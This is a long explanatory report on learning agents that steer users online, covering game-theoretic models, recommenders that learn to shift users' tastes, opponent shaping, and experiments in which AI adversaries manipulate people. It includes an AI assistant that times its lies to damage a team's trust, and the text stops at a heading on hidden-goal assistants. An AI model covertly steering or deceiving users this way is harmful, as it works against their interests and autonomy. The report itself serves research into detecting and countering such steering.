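# Learning agents that steer users online, and how users and regulators can counter them

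## The repeated game between a learning agent and a user

Many online services choose what each person sees. A video site picks the next clip, a shop picks the order of its products and sometimes their prices, an advertising network picks one advertisement from millions, and an AI assistant picks its words. The software serves its owner's goal, such as viewing time, sales or good ratings, and revises its choices after recording how people react. Economists and computer scientists model this exchange as a repeated game, in which two parties choose over and over and each one's result depends on what both did. Here, the agent is the learning system and the user is the person facing it.

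A printed catalogue and a learning agent both serve their owner's goal, but only the agent can register which page a reader lingers on and rearrange the next one. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes how Google's advertising network runs an auction in the milliseconds while a web page loads, weighing what each advertiser would pay for a click against the estimated probability that this particular user will click. According to *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Amazon also use algorithms, and many marketplaces offer such algorithms to their participants as a product.

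AI assistants fit the description once someone tunes them to a measure of success. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot whose owner charges per call. A long conversation may help a student, in which case the student and the owner both want it to continue, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs one quick answer. A therapy chatbot that keeps affirming its user may prolong the conversation while delaying the user's progress.

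### Agents whose reward depends on what users do

Burr and colleagues describe all these systems with one model. The agent picks an action, such as a set of videos to recommend, and the user responds. The response determines how much reward the agent gets and gives the agent information about the user. Then the cycle repeats.

To pick an action, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest sum. Suppose a click on clip A is worth 1 to the owner and has probability 0.3, while a click on clip B is worth 5 and has probability 0.1. The sums are 0.3 and 0.5, so the agent shows clip B. The user's own benefit enters this calculation only through its effect on the probability of a click. (Real agents often skip the full calculation and use learned shortcuts, as Burr and colleagues point out,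 but the aim is the same.)

The model sorts influence by the part of the user's decision that the agent works on:

- Coercion removes options or attaches conditions to them, as when a site makes a visitor sit through an advertisement before the video.
- Deception leaves the options alone and falsifies what they are worth. Clickbait is the everyday case.
- Trading offers the user something that serves both sides, such as a relevant article in return for a click, or a discount in return for a purchase.
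- Nudging works on habits and mental shortcuts through order, defaults, timing or social cues, without lying and without changing the payoffs.

Burr and colleagues group trading and nudging together as persuasion. They also describe a slower kind of influence, which they call second-order effects, where long exposure can change the user's beliefs or tastes and so change every later choice. For example, a reader of political news might click on what suits her, the agent would supply more of it, her views would shift, and her next clicks would teach the agent to go further. The evidence in their review is mixed on whether this loop explains political polarisation. One study they cite found that polarisation in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

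The outcome of the game depends heavily on what the agent counts as success. In a 2012 experiment described by Burr and colleagues, researchers trained a program on the most-clicked stories of six news outlets, including the BBC, to estimate what each audience found appealing. They then used it to score 33 outlets. The preferences inferred from BBC readers' clicks ranked the BBC below the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun. One explanation is that readers click on what they cannot resist rather than what they want. However, the program used only titles and short descriptions, so it measured how appealing the headlines were, and people do not choose a newspaper on that alone.

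Shirali builds the same split into a formal model. A deliberate part of the user decides whether to start watching, and an impulsive part determines how long they watch. An agent that maximises viewing time therefore learns mostly from the impulsive part.

### Prediction, steering and manipulation

An agent can do well by guessing correctly what people will do, or by changing what they do. *Performative Prediction* (2023) separates the two with a line of algebra. Let φ be the model a firm uses now and θ the model it is about to deploy, and write D(φ) and D(θ) for the behaviour that people show under each. The error the firm ends up with is

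Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term on the right is the new model's error on people as they behave today, and a firm that lowers it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by people changing their behavior once the new model is running, and a firm that lowers it is steering. *Performative Power* (2022) extends the distinction from prediction error to objectives in general, such as revenue.

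Predicting behaviour and steering it can look alike from outside. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes a hypothetical ride-sharing platform that wants to sell risk scores for its drivers to an insurer. The platform first sets its predictions, then uses reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error what earns reward, to push drivers' behaviour towards the predicted values. The insurer checks the scores, finds them accurate and buys them. A good record of prediction therefore doesn't prove that an agent left people's behaviour alone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this field, lists the tension between accurate prediction and steering outcomes among its recurring themes.

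Steering means choosing what a user sees in order to change what the user does. Much of it is welcome. For example, software that orders mathematics exercises so that a pupil learns faster has to steer the pupil to be useful. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine four criteria for identifying objectionable steering and find problems with each.

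A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. An analyst can look for one by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path runs from the agent's actions to its reward through the user's state of mind. Even if such a path exists, the agent may never have found it. A system has *intent* if it reliably acts on the incentive. Carroll and colleagues use the word for a system that can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, and they make no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to change how the agent's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence, but there is no agreement on how much adaptation would be enough.

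*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking users is a poor way to measure it, since they may be wrong about the system and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Judging *harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to define for a recommender. The alternative could be a chronological feed, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. The conclusion changes with the baseline, and choosing one is partly a value judgement.

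Given those difficulties, this report uses a working definition of manipulation as steering that is covert and works against the user's interests. Incentive and intent help to explain and predict it. Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition without intent would also include accidents, such as an agent showing a harmful item once while trying things out. The words "in order to" in the definition of steering exclude most of those accidents.

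Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the person knows about the influence. If the person knows, they call it persuasion when the person accepts the influence and coercion when the person does not. They count deception as a special case of manipulation. Recommenders rarely coerce people in the strict sense. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* observes that Spotify forces nobody to play the song it suggests, and identifies "hypernudging", the constant, personalised and often opaque rearrangement of someone's choices, as a greater concern.

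### A platform that pushes its own product

A very small game is enough to introduce the theory. Its payoffs come from an example in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020). The story about a platform is added here as an illustration and does not appear in the paper.

On each visit, a platform either pushes its own product or shows neutral results, and the user either stays or leaves. The user knows how often the platform pushes, but has to choose before finding out whether it is pushing on this visit. The platform earns 1 if it pushes and the user stays, and nothing otherwise. For the user, staying is worth 1 if the results are neutral and 0 if the platform pushes. Leaving is worth a fixed amount *a*, the value of going elsewhere, which is 0.2 in this example.

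| | User stays | User leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Platform pushes | platform 1, user 0 | platform 0, user 0.2 |
| Platform is neutral | platform 0, user 1 | platform 0, user 0.2 |

If the platform always pushes, the user leaves and the platform gets nothing. It does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Let *x* be the probability of a push. Staying then gives the user an average payoff of 1 − *x*, and leaving gives 0.2. The user's best response, the action with the highest payoff against the platform's strategy, is to stay as long as 1 − *x* is at least 0.2, or *x* is at most 0.8. So the platform commits to *x* = 0.8, the user stays, and the average payoffs per visit are 0.8 for the platform and 0.2 for the user.

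At exactly 0.8 the user is indifferent, and the theory assumes by convention that an indifferent user does what the platform prefers. This assumption matters little, because at *x* = 0.79 the platform gives up only 0.01 and the user is strictly better off staying, with 0.21 instead of 0.2.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds. The leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing when the follower best-responds. Here that value is 0.8, or 1 − *a* in general. We call this the honest solution because the user has responded according to its true preferences.

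Without the commitment, if the platform and user chose at the same time, pushing would never give the platform a lower payoff than neutrality, and would give it a higher one whenever the user might stay. The user would expect a push and leave, so the platform would get 0 and the user 0.2. Commitment therefore raises the platform's payoff by 0.8 without changing the user's.

A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Because the user can always leave, the platform's maximin payoff is 0 and the user's is 0.2. In the honest solution, the user gets only this 0.2, despite understanding the platform's policy perfectly and responding to it perfectly. Each visit on which the user stays creates a total payoff of 1, and the platform takes all of it except the user's outside option. A better outside option increases the user's share. With *a* = 0.5,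 for example, the platform can push only half the time. A user can also get a larger share by convincingly acting as though leaving were worth more than it is.

Which side leads is partly a modelling choice. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) assume that the platform declares its algorithm first and the user responds with full knowledge of it, though they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. In Shirali's model, users lead by committing to habits, and the platform uses its abundant data to learn those habits and best-respond. In practice, the leader is whichever side keeps its behaviour fixed long enough for the other to learn it. Platforms run experiments and retrain their algorithms, so users lead more often than they realise, usually without having chosen what to commit to.

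Whether a user can use that position depends on how far ahead the user looks. A myopic user picks what is best now, while a strategic user also weighs how today's action will change what the agent does later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a song. Someone who listens for 50 seconds enjoys those seconds equally whether she then clicks "like" or "dislike", so a myopic user has no reason to care which she clicks, but a strategic user does because the click may change which songs come next. In the platform example, a strategic user might leave at a push rate of 0.7, accepting a loss today in the hope of a lower rate tomorrow.

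### Regret, and what learning gets the user

So far we have assumed that the user knows *x*. A real user has to learn from experience which choice gives the best payoff. Regret, the usual measure of how well a learner has done, is the total payoff from using the best single action in every round minus the learner's actual total. Suppose the platform pushes in the first round and is neutral in the next two, while the user stays, leaves and then stays again.

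| Round | Platform | User | User earned | Staying would pay | Leaving would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | push | stays | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | neutral | leaves | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | neutral | stays | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 |

The best single action was to stay throughout, for a total of 2. The user earned 1.2, so the regret is 0.8, or about 0.27 a round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the sequence of payoffs. The name is slightly misleading, because regret is measured only against the best fixed action. A user who had left on the push and stayed for the neutral results would have earned 2.2, more than either fixed action.

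The obvious rule, doing whatever has earned the most so far, fails this test. Hartline proves that every rule without randomness fails it, because an opponent who can predict the next action can always make that action the wrong one. In the platform example, the opponent would push whenever the user is about to stay and be neutral whenever the user is about to leave. A short calculation shows that the user's regret is then at least 0.16 a round, however long the game lasts.

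Learners can avoid this by randomising. A standard method, Exponential Weights, gives each action a weight that grows with its past payoff and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. If a payoff of 1 doubles the weight, the totals in the table give staying a weight of 4 and leaving a weight of about 1.5, so the user would stay in round 4 with a probability of about 0.73. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen learning rate, the expected regret per round is at most about 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000. These bounds assume that the learner sees the payoffs of both actions after each round. A user who leaves does not find out whether the results would have been neutral, so has to keep trying each option occasionally, which slows learning.

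None of this wins the user a larger share. Hartline shows that if the leader plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, any no-regret learner settles on the best response to it. Against a platform that pushes 79 per cent of the time, the learner finds that staying yields 0.21 and leaving yields 0.2, so it stays and ends up only 0.01 better off than if it had left on the first day.

Some no-regret learners let a leader who changes its behaviour over time keep earning more than its Stackelberg value. Hartline calls such learning algorithms "manipulable", whether or not the leader acts covertly. Learners with low swap regret, a stricter standard, are safe from this. Elsewhere in machine learning, "strategic manipulation" means users gaming a system, which is nearly the reverse of what "manipulation" means here.

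The platform must also learn, because it doesn't know that *a* is 0.2. With two actions on each side, it only has to search for one number between 0 and 1, as *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes for a game of the same size. But setting the push rate slightly too high is much worse than setting it slightly too low. A platform that sets it at 0.79 loses a hundredth of a point per visit, while one that sets it at 0.81 loses everything because the user leaves.

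## How an agent learns a user's responses and acts on them

An agent dealing with real people has to find limits such as the 0.8 push rate by trial and error, and people's responses vary for reasons it cannot observe. The simplest approach is to estimate how users respond and choose the best action given that estimate. An agent that plans further ahead can also gain by changing what users like or influencing how they learn.

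### Estimating the response function

Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents*, present an algorithm, STACKELUCB, that estimates responses and chooses actions at the same time. They designed it for problems such as traffic control, but in an online service, too, the agent acts first, and the other side sees the action and responds.

Let *x* be the agent's action, *y* the user's response and θ the user's type, a list of numbers that describes the user. The response function *b*(*x*, θ) gives the response of a user of type θ to action *x*. The agent knows its own reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for every action and response, but it has to learn *b*. In each round it goes through these steps:

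1. It picks an action at random according to a list of probabilities. At the start, every action is equally likely.
2. The user responds. The agent records the user's type and a noisy measurement of the response.
3. The agent fits an estimate μ of the response function by kernel regression. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two situations are, and the regression uses those scores to predict new responses from past ones. It also gives an uncertainty σ, which is small where the agent has plenty of similar data.
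4. The agent forms a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ. In theory β is large enough that the true response function very probably lies between the bounds everywhere.
5. For every action, tried or not, the agent computes an optimistic reward, the highest reward that any response between the bounds would bring. It multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × optimistic reward), where η sets the speed of learning, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

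The regression in step 3 has an exact formula. Let *Y* list the past responses, *k* the similarity of the new situation to each past one, and *K* the similarities of the past situations to one another. Then

μ = *k*ᵀ(*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹*Y* and σ² = *s* − *k*ᵀ(*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹*k*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, λ limits how closely the estimate follows noise and *s* is the similarity of the new situation to itself. The responses *Y* appear in the estimate but not in the uncertainty. The agent's confidence depends on which situations it has tried, and contradictory answers do nothing to lower it.

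Step 5 is the Exponential Weights method from the previous section, with optimistic guesses in place of the payoffs that the agent didn't observe. To see why optimism helps, suppose a platform can choose among three push rates and earns *x* times *y*, where *y* is the share of a session for which the user stays. The numbers are invented.

| Push rate | Estimated share | Range between bounds | Estimated reward | Optimistic reward |
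|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.27 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10–0.70 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The platform would choose 0.5 if it relied only on its estimates. The optimistic rewards favour 0.8, because the platform has rarely tried it and the user might stay for as much as 70 per cent of the session. With equal starting probabilities and η = 1, the update gives the three rates probabilities of 28.6, 33.7 and 37.7 per cent. Trying 0.8 more often then narrows the range for how much of the session the user might stay. If that range shrinks to 0.25–0.45, the optimistic reward for 0.8 falls to 0.36 and probability starts to move back towards 0.5. A sudden bout of heavy pushing may therefore be an experiment rather than a settled policy.

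### What the learning costs the agent

Sessa and colleagues measure performance by the agent's regret over the sequence of users it meets. They prove that after *T* rounds, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

*R*(*T*) ≤ √(½ *T* ln *N*) + √(½ *T* ln(1/δ)) + 4*L*β√(*T*λγ),

where *N* is the number of actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each term pays for something different:

- √(½ *T* ln *N*) is the cost of searching for the best action while users arrive in an order that the agent can't predict. With 41 actions and 10,000 rounds it comes to about 136 points, or 0.014 a round. Ten times as many actions would raise it only to about 173.
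- √(½ *T* ln(1/δ)) allows for bad luck in the agent's own random draws. With δ = 0.05 it adds about 122 points over the same 10,000 rounds.
- 4*L*β√(*T*λγ) is the cost of not knowing the response function. *L* measures how sharply the agent's reward changes with the response. The multiplier β has to be larger when responses are noisy or the response function is irregular. The "maximum information gain" γ measures how much *T* observations could reveal about the function, so it is large when there is a lot to learn.

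For two common kernels, the linear and the squared-exponential, γ grows so slowly that regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the agent faces the same type of user in every round, it can drop the random draws and always take the action with the highest optimistic reward. Its regret then comes only from having to learn the response function.

Sessa and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, neither of which involves manipulating users. In one, a traffic operator routes 300 vehicles through a model of the Sioux Falls road network, choosing among 41 plans while other drivers pick their routes in response. STACKELUCB had lower regret than EXP3, a standard method that learns only from the rewards of the actions it takes. STACKELUCB also did about as well as a method that requires data on how drivers would have responded to every plan.

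In the other simulation, park rangers spread their patrols over 25 areas, and poachers who know the patrol strategy choose where to strike. The rangers used the version for a single type of opponent and found the best of 525 strategies in about 60 rounds, not counting 100 random observations that Sessa and colleagues used beforehand to tune the kernel. They did better than a plan based on 1,000 randomly chosen observations, which suggests that choosing what to test matters more than collecting a lot of data. A rival method that learned the reward of each patrol without modelling the poachers either learned more slowly or settled on a worse strategy.

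The simulated poachers respond to each patrol strategy without planning ahead. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) considers an opponent who knows the agent's learning algorithm and plans a whole sequence of moves against it. The agent knows only which payoff functions the opponent might have and the probability of each. It chooses its learning algorithm the way a Stackelberg leader chooses a strategy, by working out how each possible opponent would respond.

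If the agent considers only no-regret algorithms, a computer can find the best one efficiently. Without that restriction, the method's running time can grow exponentially when both the game and the list of opponents are large. A key step is provably NP-hard, so an efficient method for it probably doesn't exist. An agent can therefore prepare for strategic users, but it needs a good list of what those users might want.

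### Recommenders that gain by changing the user

STACKELUCB learns the response function but cannot plan to change it, whereas a recommender that uses reinforcement learning can. It tracks a state, usually the user's recent clicks, and chooses items for their effect on total future reward. An item that brings little reward now is worth showing if it makes the user easier to please later. As Carroll and colleagues point out in the manipulation paper discussed earlier, no recommender can get someone addicted in a single step, but one that plans over many steps might.

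Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that making a recommender count only the next click can fail as a safeguard. In their small test, a learner can "cooperate" with its future self by giving up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. Always cooperating earns 0 points a round and never cooperating earns −0.5, but a learner that counts only the present reward should never cooperate.

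Ordinary learners passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate had often earned more by the time of the comparison, so the training kept and copied them. The population became far-sighted even though no single learner looked ahead. A simple form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed in three runs out of five without this selection, even though it was set to ignore the future.

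Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy news recommender, where seeing a topic increases a reader's interest in it and bored readers leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by a larger amount. Their remedy was to rotate the learners among separate groups of users so that none of them benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small tests but poorly in the recommender.

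Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show what such a policy can look like. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each simulated reader, choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader starts out clicking on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Each article from the opposing side makes her more partisan, until she clicks on her own side's articles with probability 0.75. (The rule is a crude version of a finding from research on social media.)

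The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify which side the reader was on. In the second quarter it showed her mostly articles from the opposing side, and in the second half it showed her articles from her own side, which she now liked even more. Showing an opposing article immediately lowers expected clicks by 0.3, but it can help raise the expected clicks on every later article from her own side by up to 0.35. The recommender didn't use this pattern with centrists, whose tastes it couldn't shift, but it repeated it with partisan readers who weren't in its training data.

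A crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much as the polarising policy, but training converged on the polarising policy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it. To separate such cases from accidents, they propose that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

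In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured the harm using simulated users. These users can drift towards tastes that make their choices more predictable, which makes them easier to engage. The researchers scored the items that users chose against their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

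| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31 per cent over the short-sighted recommender, but the content users consumed had about zero value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, but it is 30 per cent of what the unpenalised recommender achieved, and an owner who earns money from engagement has little reason to accept it voluntarily.

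They also trained a model of users only on past recommendations and choices, which a real platform would have. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's combined score as 8.91 instead of the true 6.33.

In all of these simulations, the researchers made it possible for recommendations to change users. The results are good evidence that an agent will learn to change users if that increases its reward. They don't show how much changing users would increase reward on a real platform, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured this.

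### Agents that shape another learner

Users can learn from experience, and so can software that acts for them. An agent can take advantage of this by choosing actions based on what they will teach the user or the software. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced one such method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They tested it on software playing against software, but its rule is easy to apply to the game between a platform and its users.

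Let *x* be the push rate, *q* the probability that the user stays, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ the average payoffs of the platform and the user. A naive learner moves its own number in whichever direction raises its payoff and treats the other side as fixed. LOLA considers what the platform's payoff will be after the user has taken one naive learning step. The push rate then changes by

δ[∂*V*₁/∂*x* + η(∂*V*₁/∂*q*)(∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*q*)],

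where δ is the platform's step size and η the user's. The part after the plus sign multiplies the platform's gain from a user who is readier to stay by the effect of the push rate on what the user learns.

In the platform game *V*₁ = *xq* and *V*₂ = 0.2 + *q*(0.8 − *x*), so the bracket equals *q* − η*x*. A naive platform would use *q* alone, which is never negative, and would keep raising the push rate. With *q* = 0.6, *x* = 0.7 and η = 1, LOLA gives −0.1 and the platform lowers the push rate. If the user learns half as fast (η = 0.5), LOLA gives 0.25 and the platform raises it. A user who adjusts faster therefore holds the platform back more.

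LOLA can benefit both sides. Foerster and colleagues tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any one round, although both would do better if both cooperated. Two naive learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA learners learned to cooperate through tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move. Against a naive learner, however, LOLA scored higher than its opponent.

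LOLA depends on its opponent being a naive learner, and two papers trace its failures to this dependence. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), LOLA agents push ahead, expecting the opponent to give way. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that LOLA is inconsistent against any other kind of learner, including another LOLA agent.

A more direct approach is to reward the other learner. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent has a separate incentive function that sets how much reward it gives others for their actions. The recipients learn from these incentives plus their ordinary rewards. The agent giving the incentives then observes how the recipients behave after learning, and adjusts the incentives to increase its own reward minus what it gave away. A shop that tunes its discounts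 to build a buying habit would be doing something similar.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which one player must pull a lever, for a penalty of 1, so that another can leave by a door and gain 10. Letting the second player reward the first works badly with standard reinforcement learning, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after many more games, and the player who gave it never learns that it caused the change. Agents that explicitly calculated how a reward would affect the recipient's learning consistently found the best solution. This calculation requires a model of how the recipient learns, which is harder to get for a person than for a program.

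### Five assumptions about the user

Every method above relies on predicting how the user will respond, and the accuracy of those predictions depends mainly on five assumptions. Sessa and colleagues do not list them, but each corresponds to a part of STACKELUCB when the opponent is a user.

1. The user is myopic. STACKELUCB writes the response as *b*(*x*, θ), so it depends on the current action and the user's type, and not on anything the user hopes to gain later. When the strategic user of the earlier example leaves at a push rate of 0.7, the agent records her as someone who dislikes that rate, underestimates what she would put up with, and pushes less than it could. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues observe that earlier methods for learning how to lead typically assume a follower who best-responds in every round or who follows a known kind of learning rule.

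2. The user answers according to true preferences. This enters when the agent treats the fitted response function as the user's best response. Suppose a user consistently acts as though leaving were worth 0.5, when it is really worth 0.2. The agent learns the act perfectly and settles on a push rate of about 0.5. It earns 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the user gets 0.5 instead of 0.2. Its regret still looks close to zero, because regret compares its reward with what other actions would have earned against the same pretence. The usual measure of success therefore gives the owner no sign of the loss.

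3. The user is stable over time. The regression pools all past responses and gives an old one the same standing as a new one. If a user's tastes change in a way that the recorded type doesn't capture, the old data pull the estimate towards the person she used to be. The uncertainty σ doesn't rise to warn the agent, since the responses play no part in its formula. The true response can then lie outside the bounds, and the guarantee on regret no longer holds. Recommenders based on reinforcement learning can allow for change, but mainly for change that follows from their own recommendations.

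4. The user resembles similar users. This is the job of the kernel, which lets the agent apply what it learned from one person to another, and from one action to a similar action. If people with similar records respond differently, the agent carries over the wrong lesson and has to learn about each of them separately, which raises γ and the cost of learning. Sharp limits like the one in the platform game cause trouble as well, because a smooth curve is least accurate at exactly the point where the platform wants to operate.

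5. The user acts alone. STACKELUCB treats the error in each measured response as noise that averages out to zero. If many users agree to respond falsely in the same direction, their errors add up, and the agent learns the false response for them and for everyone who resembles them. Agreeing only on who turns up when would not break the guarantee, which holds for users arriving in any order. The simulated drivers in the traffic experiment never coordinate at all: each picks the faster of two routes as though the operator's vehicles were the only ones on the road.

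## Experiments in which agents steered people

The simulated users in the previous section reacted to recommendations as researchers had programmed them to. Real people may react differently, so researchers have also tested agents on human subjects in simple computer games, team quizzes and conversations. The results are good evidence that an agent can steer people, but weaker evidence about whether it must first learn about each person. That question matters to users who hope to avoid being steered by making themselves hard to learn about.

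### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their agent in two stages. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, on records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions, so that it could predict each player's next choice. They then froze this "learner model" and trained a second program, the adversary, to push the model's choices towards a chosen goal. After this training, the adversary played against new people. In two of the three games, the learner model followed each person's moves and gave the adversary a running summary of them.

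The first stage is needed because reinforcement learning takes far more practice games than people could play. A company that already holds customer records could train a similar model on them and reuse it for many goals. However, the adversary is trained only against the model, and the model learned from ordinary play, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations that an adversary creates. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. The final networks had between 3 and 10 units, according to their supplement.

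In the first game, players chose between a left and a right square and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It tried to draw players to one target square, but had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game. It learned from the records of 484 people and was then tested on 157 new ones, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from equal rewards.

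The adversary steered the player by placing rewards on the other square when she was unlikely to pick it. Suppose, for illustration, that she picks the target with probability 0.9 whenever the adversary places a reward. On average, she will see 22.5 of the 25 rewards on the target and 2.5 of the 25 on the other square, so the target will seem far better. In simulations, the adversary started with a run of rewards on the target, placed them there less often once the player had settled on it, and then used up the other square's rewards while the player kept choosing the target.

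In the illustration, the player still collects 25 rewards, the number she would expect if she chose by tossing a coin. A strong preference for the target therefore shows that the adversary steered her, but not that she earned fewer rewards as a result.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the standard reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, and then swapped the opponents. The adversary built for people drew Q-learners to the target 55.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for the one built for Q-learning. The adversary built for Q-learning drew the model of people to the target 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for the one built for people. Measured from 50 per cent, each swap removed more than two thirds of the effect. This is encouraging for users who can behave unlike the people the agent learned from, but the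 swap involved only simulated players, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to try behaving differently.

The second game tested self-control. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about the player. Even so, 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people had made more mistakes in the training data. It still spread them out, because a cluster would have made players alert again.

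The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round the player received 20 units and could invest some of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries that differed only in their goal. The first was trained to maximise its own earnings. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 players than a partner that repaid at random. The second was trained to equalise earnings, and it narrowed the gap between itself and its players. If a player invested 10 units, for example, it would return about 10 of the resulting 30, leaving each side with about 20.

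All three games were short. The researchers recruited players online and paid them 40 cents, plus a cent for each reward or unit in the first and third games. On a real platform, both the agent and its users would have more at stake and much longer to learn.

### An assistant that chose when to mislead

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to trust within a group. In the experiment, 75 university students played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three, with an AI assistant as a fourth member. In each round, the students answered alone, compared answers with one another and the assistant, and then divided "influence points" among all four members. The team earned the points it had given to members with the right answer, so knowing whom to trust raised its score. The students saw the correct answer after every round.

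The assistant behaved well for the first ten rounds and was right 75 per cent of the time. In the next 15 it tried to lower the team's score. Constant lying would have ruined its credibility, so it used a model of trust to work out when a wrong answer would do the most damage. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was wrong in that round.

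Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of trust. The first came from psychology and treats trust as a random quantity,

*t* ~ Beta(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ, 1 + *w*ᶠ*n*ᶠ),

where *n*ₛ and *n*ᶠ count the assistant's right and wrong answers and the weights *w* set how strongly people react to each. With both weights equal to 1, an assistant with seven right answers and three wrong ones has an average trust of 8/12, or 0.67. One more wrong answer lowers it to 8/13, or 0.62. The second model was a neural network fitted to data, which used a summary of the last five rounds.

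Scores fell under both attacks, but only the drop caused by the neural network was statistically significant (p < 0.01, against p = 0.12 for the psychological model). The difference between the attacks was also significant. Agents with better models of people therefore seem more dangerous, but the experiment needs repeating because the groups had only 12 and 13 teams.

Over the rounds, the students learned to give fewer points to the assistant's answers, but they didn't learn to give more to their best player or fewer to their worst. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have damaged the best player's standing by agreeing with that player's mistakes. They also suggest that the players may have been too similar in accuracy for anyone to tell them apart.

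The main weakness is that no team played the last 15 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the fall. Also, no assistant lied at random, so it is hard to separate the harm done by clever timing from the harm done by bad advice in general.

Musaffar and colleagues also tested whether handing the decision to the user's software would protect against the attack. They gave four language models the teams' records and chat logs and asked them to divide the points. The attack significantly lowered the scores of all four, with the largest drops in the two reasoning models, partly because their scores were higher without the attack.

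### Assistants with a hidden goal

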